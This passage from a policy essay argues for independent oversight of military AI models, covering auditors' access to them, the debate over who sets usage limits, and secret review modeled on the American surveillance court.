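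Safety institutes such as CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute know how to test models, but they work largely by agreement and cannot require a defence ministry to hand one over. A government could address this by letting its auditor or inspector general demand access and bring the institute's testers. It would need to give some of those testers security clearance in advance, since waiting until after an incident could delay the inspection by months.

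### Who should set the limits

The White House defends NSPM-11 by appealing to the chain of command. Voters choose a president and can remove one, but nobody elects the executives who write a usage policy. This is a good argument against letting a vendor decide how an army may fight, but a weaker one for letting the army's own leadership decide alone, since Congress is also elected and a law is harder to change than a memorandum. The prohibitions that came with NSM-25 lasted less than two years before another president removed them.

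Even a limit with full democratic backing needs someone to check that the agency follows it. An agency that has spent years on a model and promised it to commanders has strong reasons to interpret an unclear test result in the model's favor. During the dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon official who wrote the risk assessment was also negotiating the contract. A state that builds its own model loses a vendor's outside scrutiny, so it needs more independent oversight than a state that uses a vendor's model.

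The American surveillance court shows that classified work can be reviewed in secret, though defence officials can reasonably object that outside reviewers may leak secrets or delay urgent work. Since 1978 the court's judges have examined classified requests to spy on people, and they have repeatedly found that agencies broke the rules. But they often learned of the breaches from the agencies themselves, and for decades they heard almost only from government lawyers. In 2015 Congress allowed the court to appoint outside lawyers to argue the other side. Reviewers of a secret model would also need someone to argue against the government, as well as the right to run their own tests.

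In an emergency, an agency could use a model before review, as long as the review took place within a fixed number of days and the reviewers could still order the agency to stop. The legislature would write the forbidden uses into law, and the agency would choose and run the model. Outside testers would report to both the auditor and the committee that approves the agency's budget.
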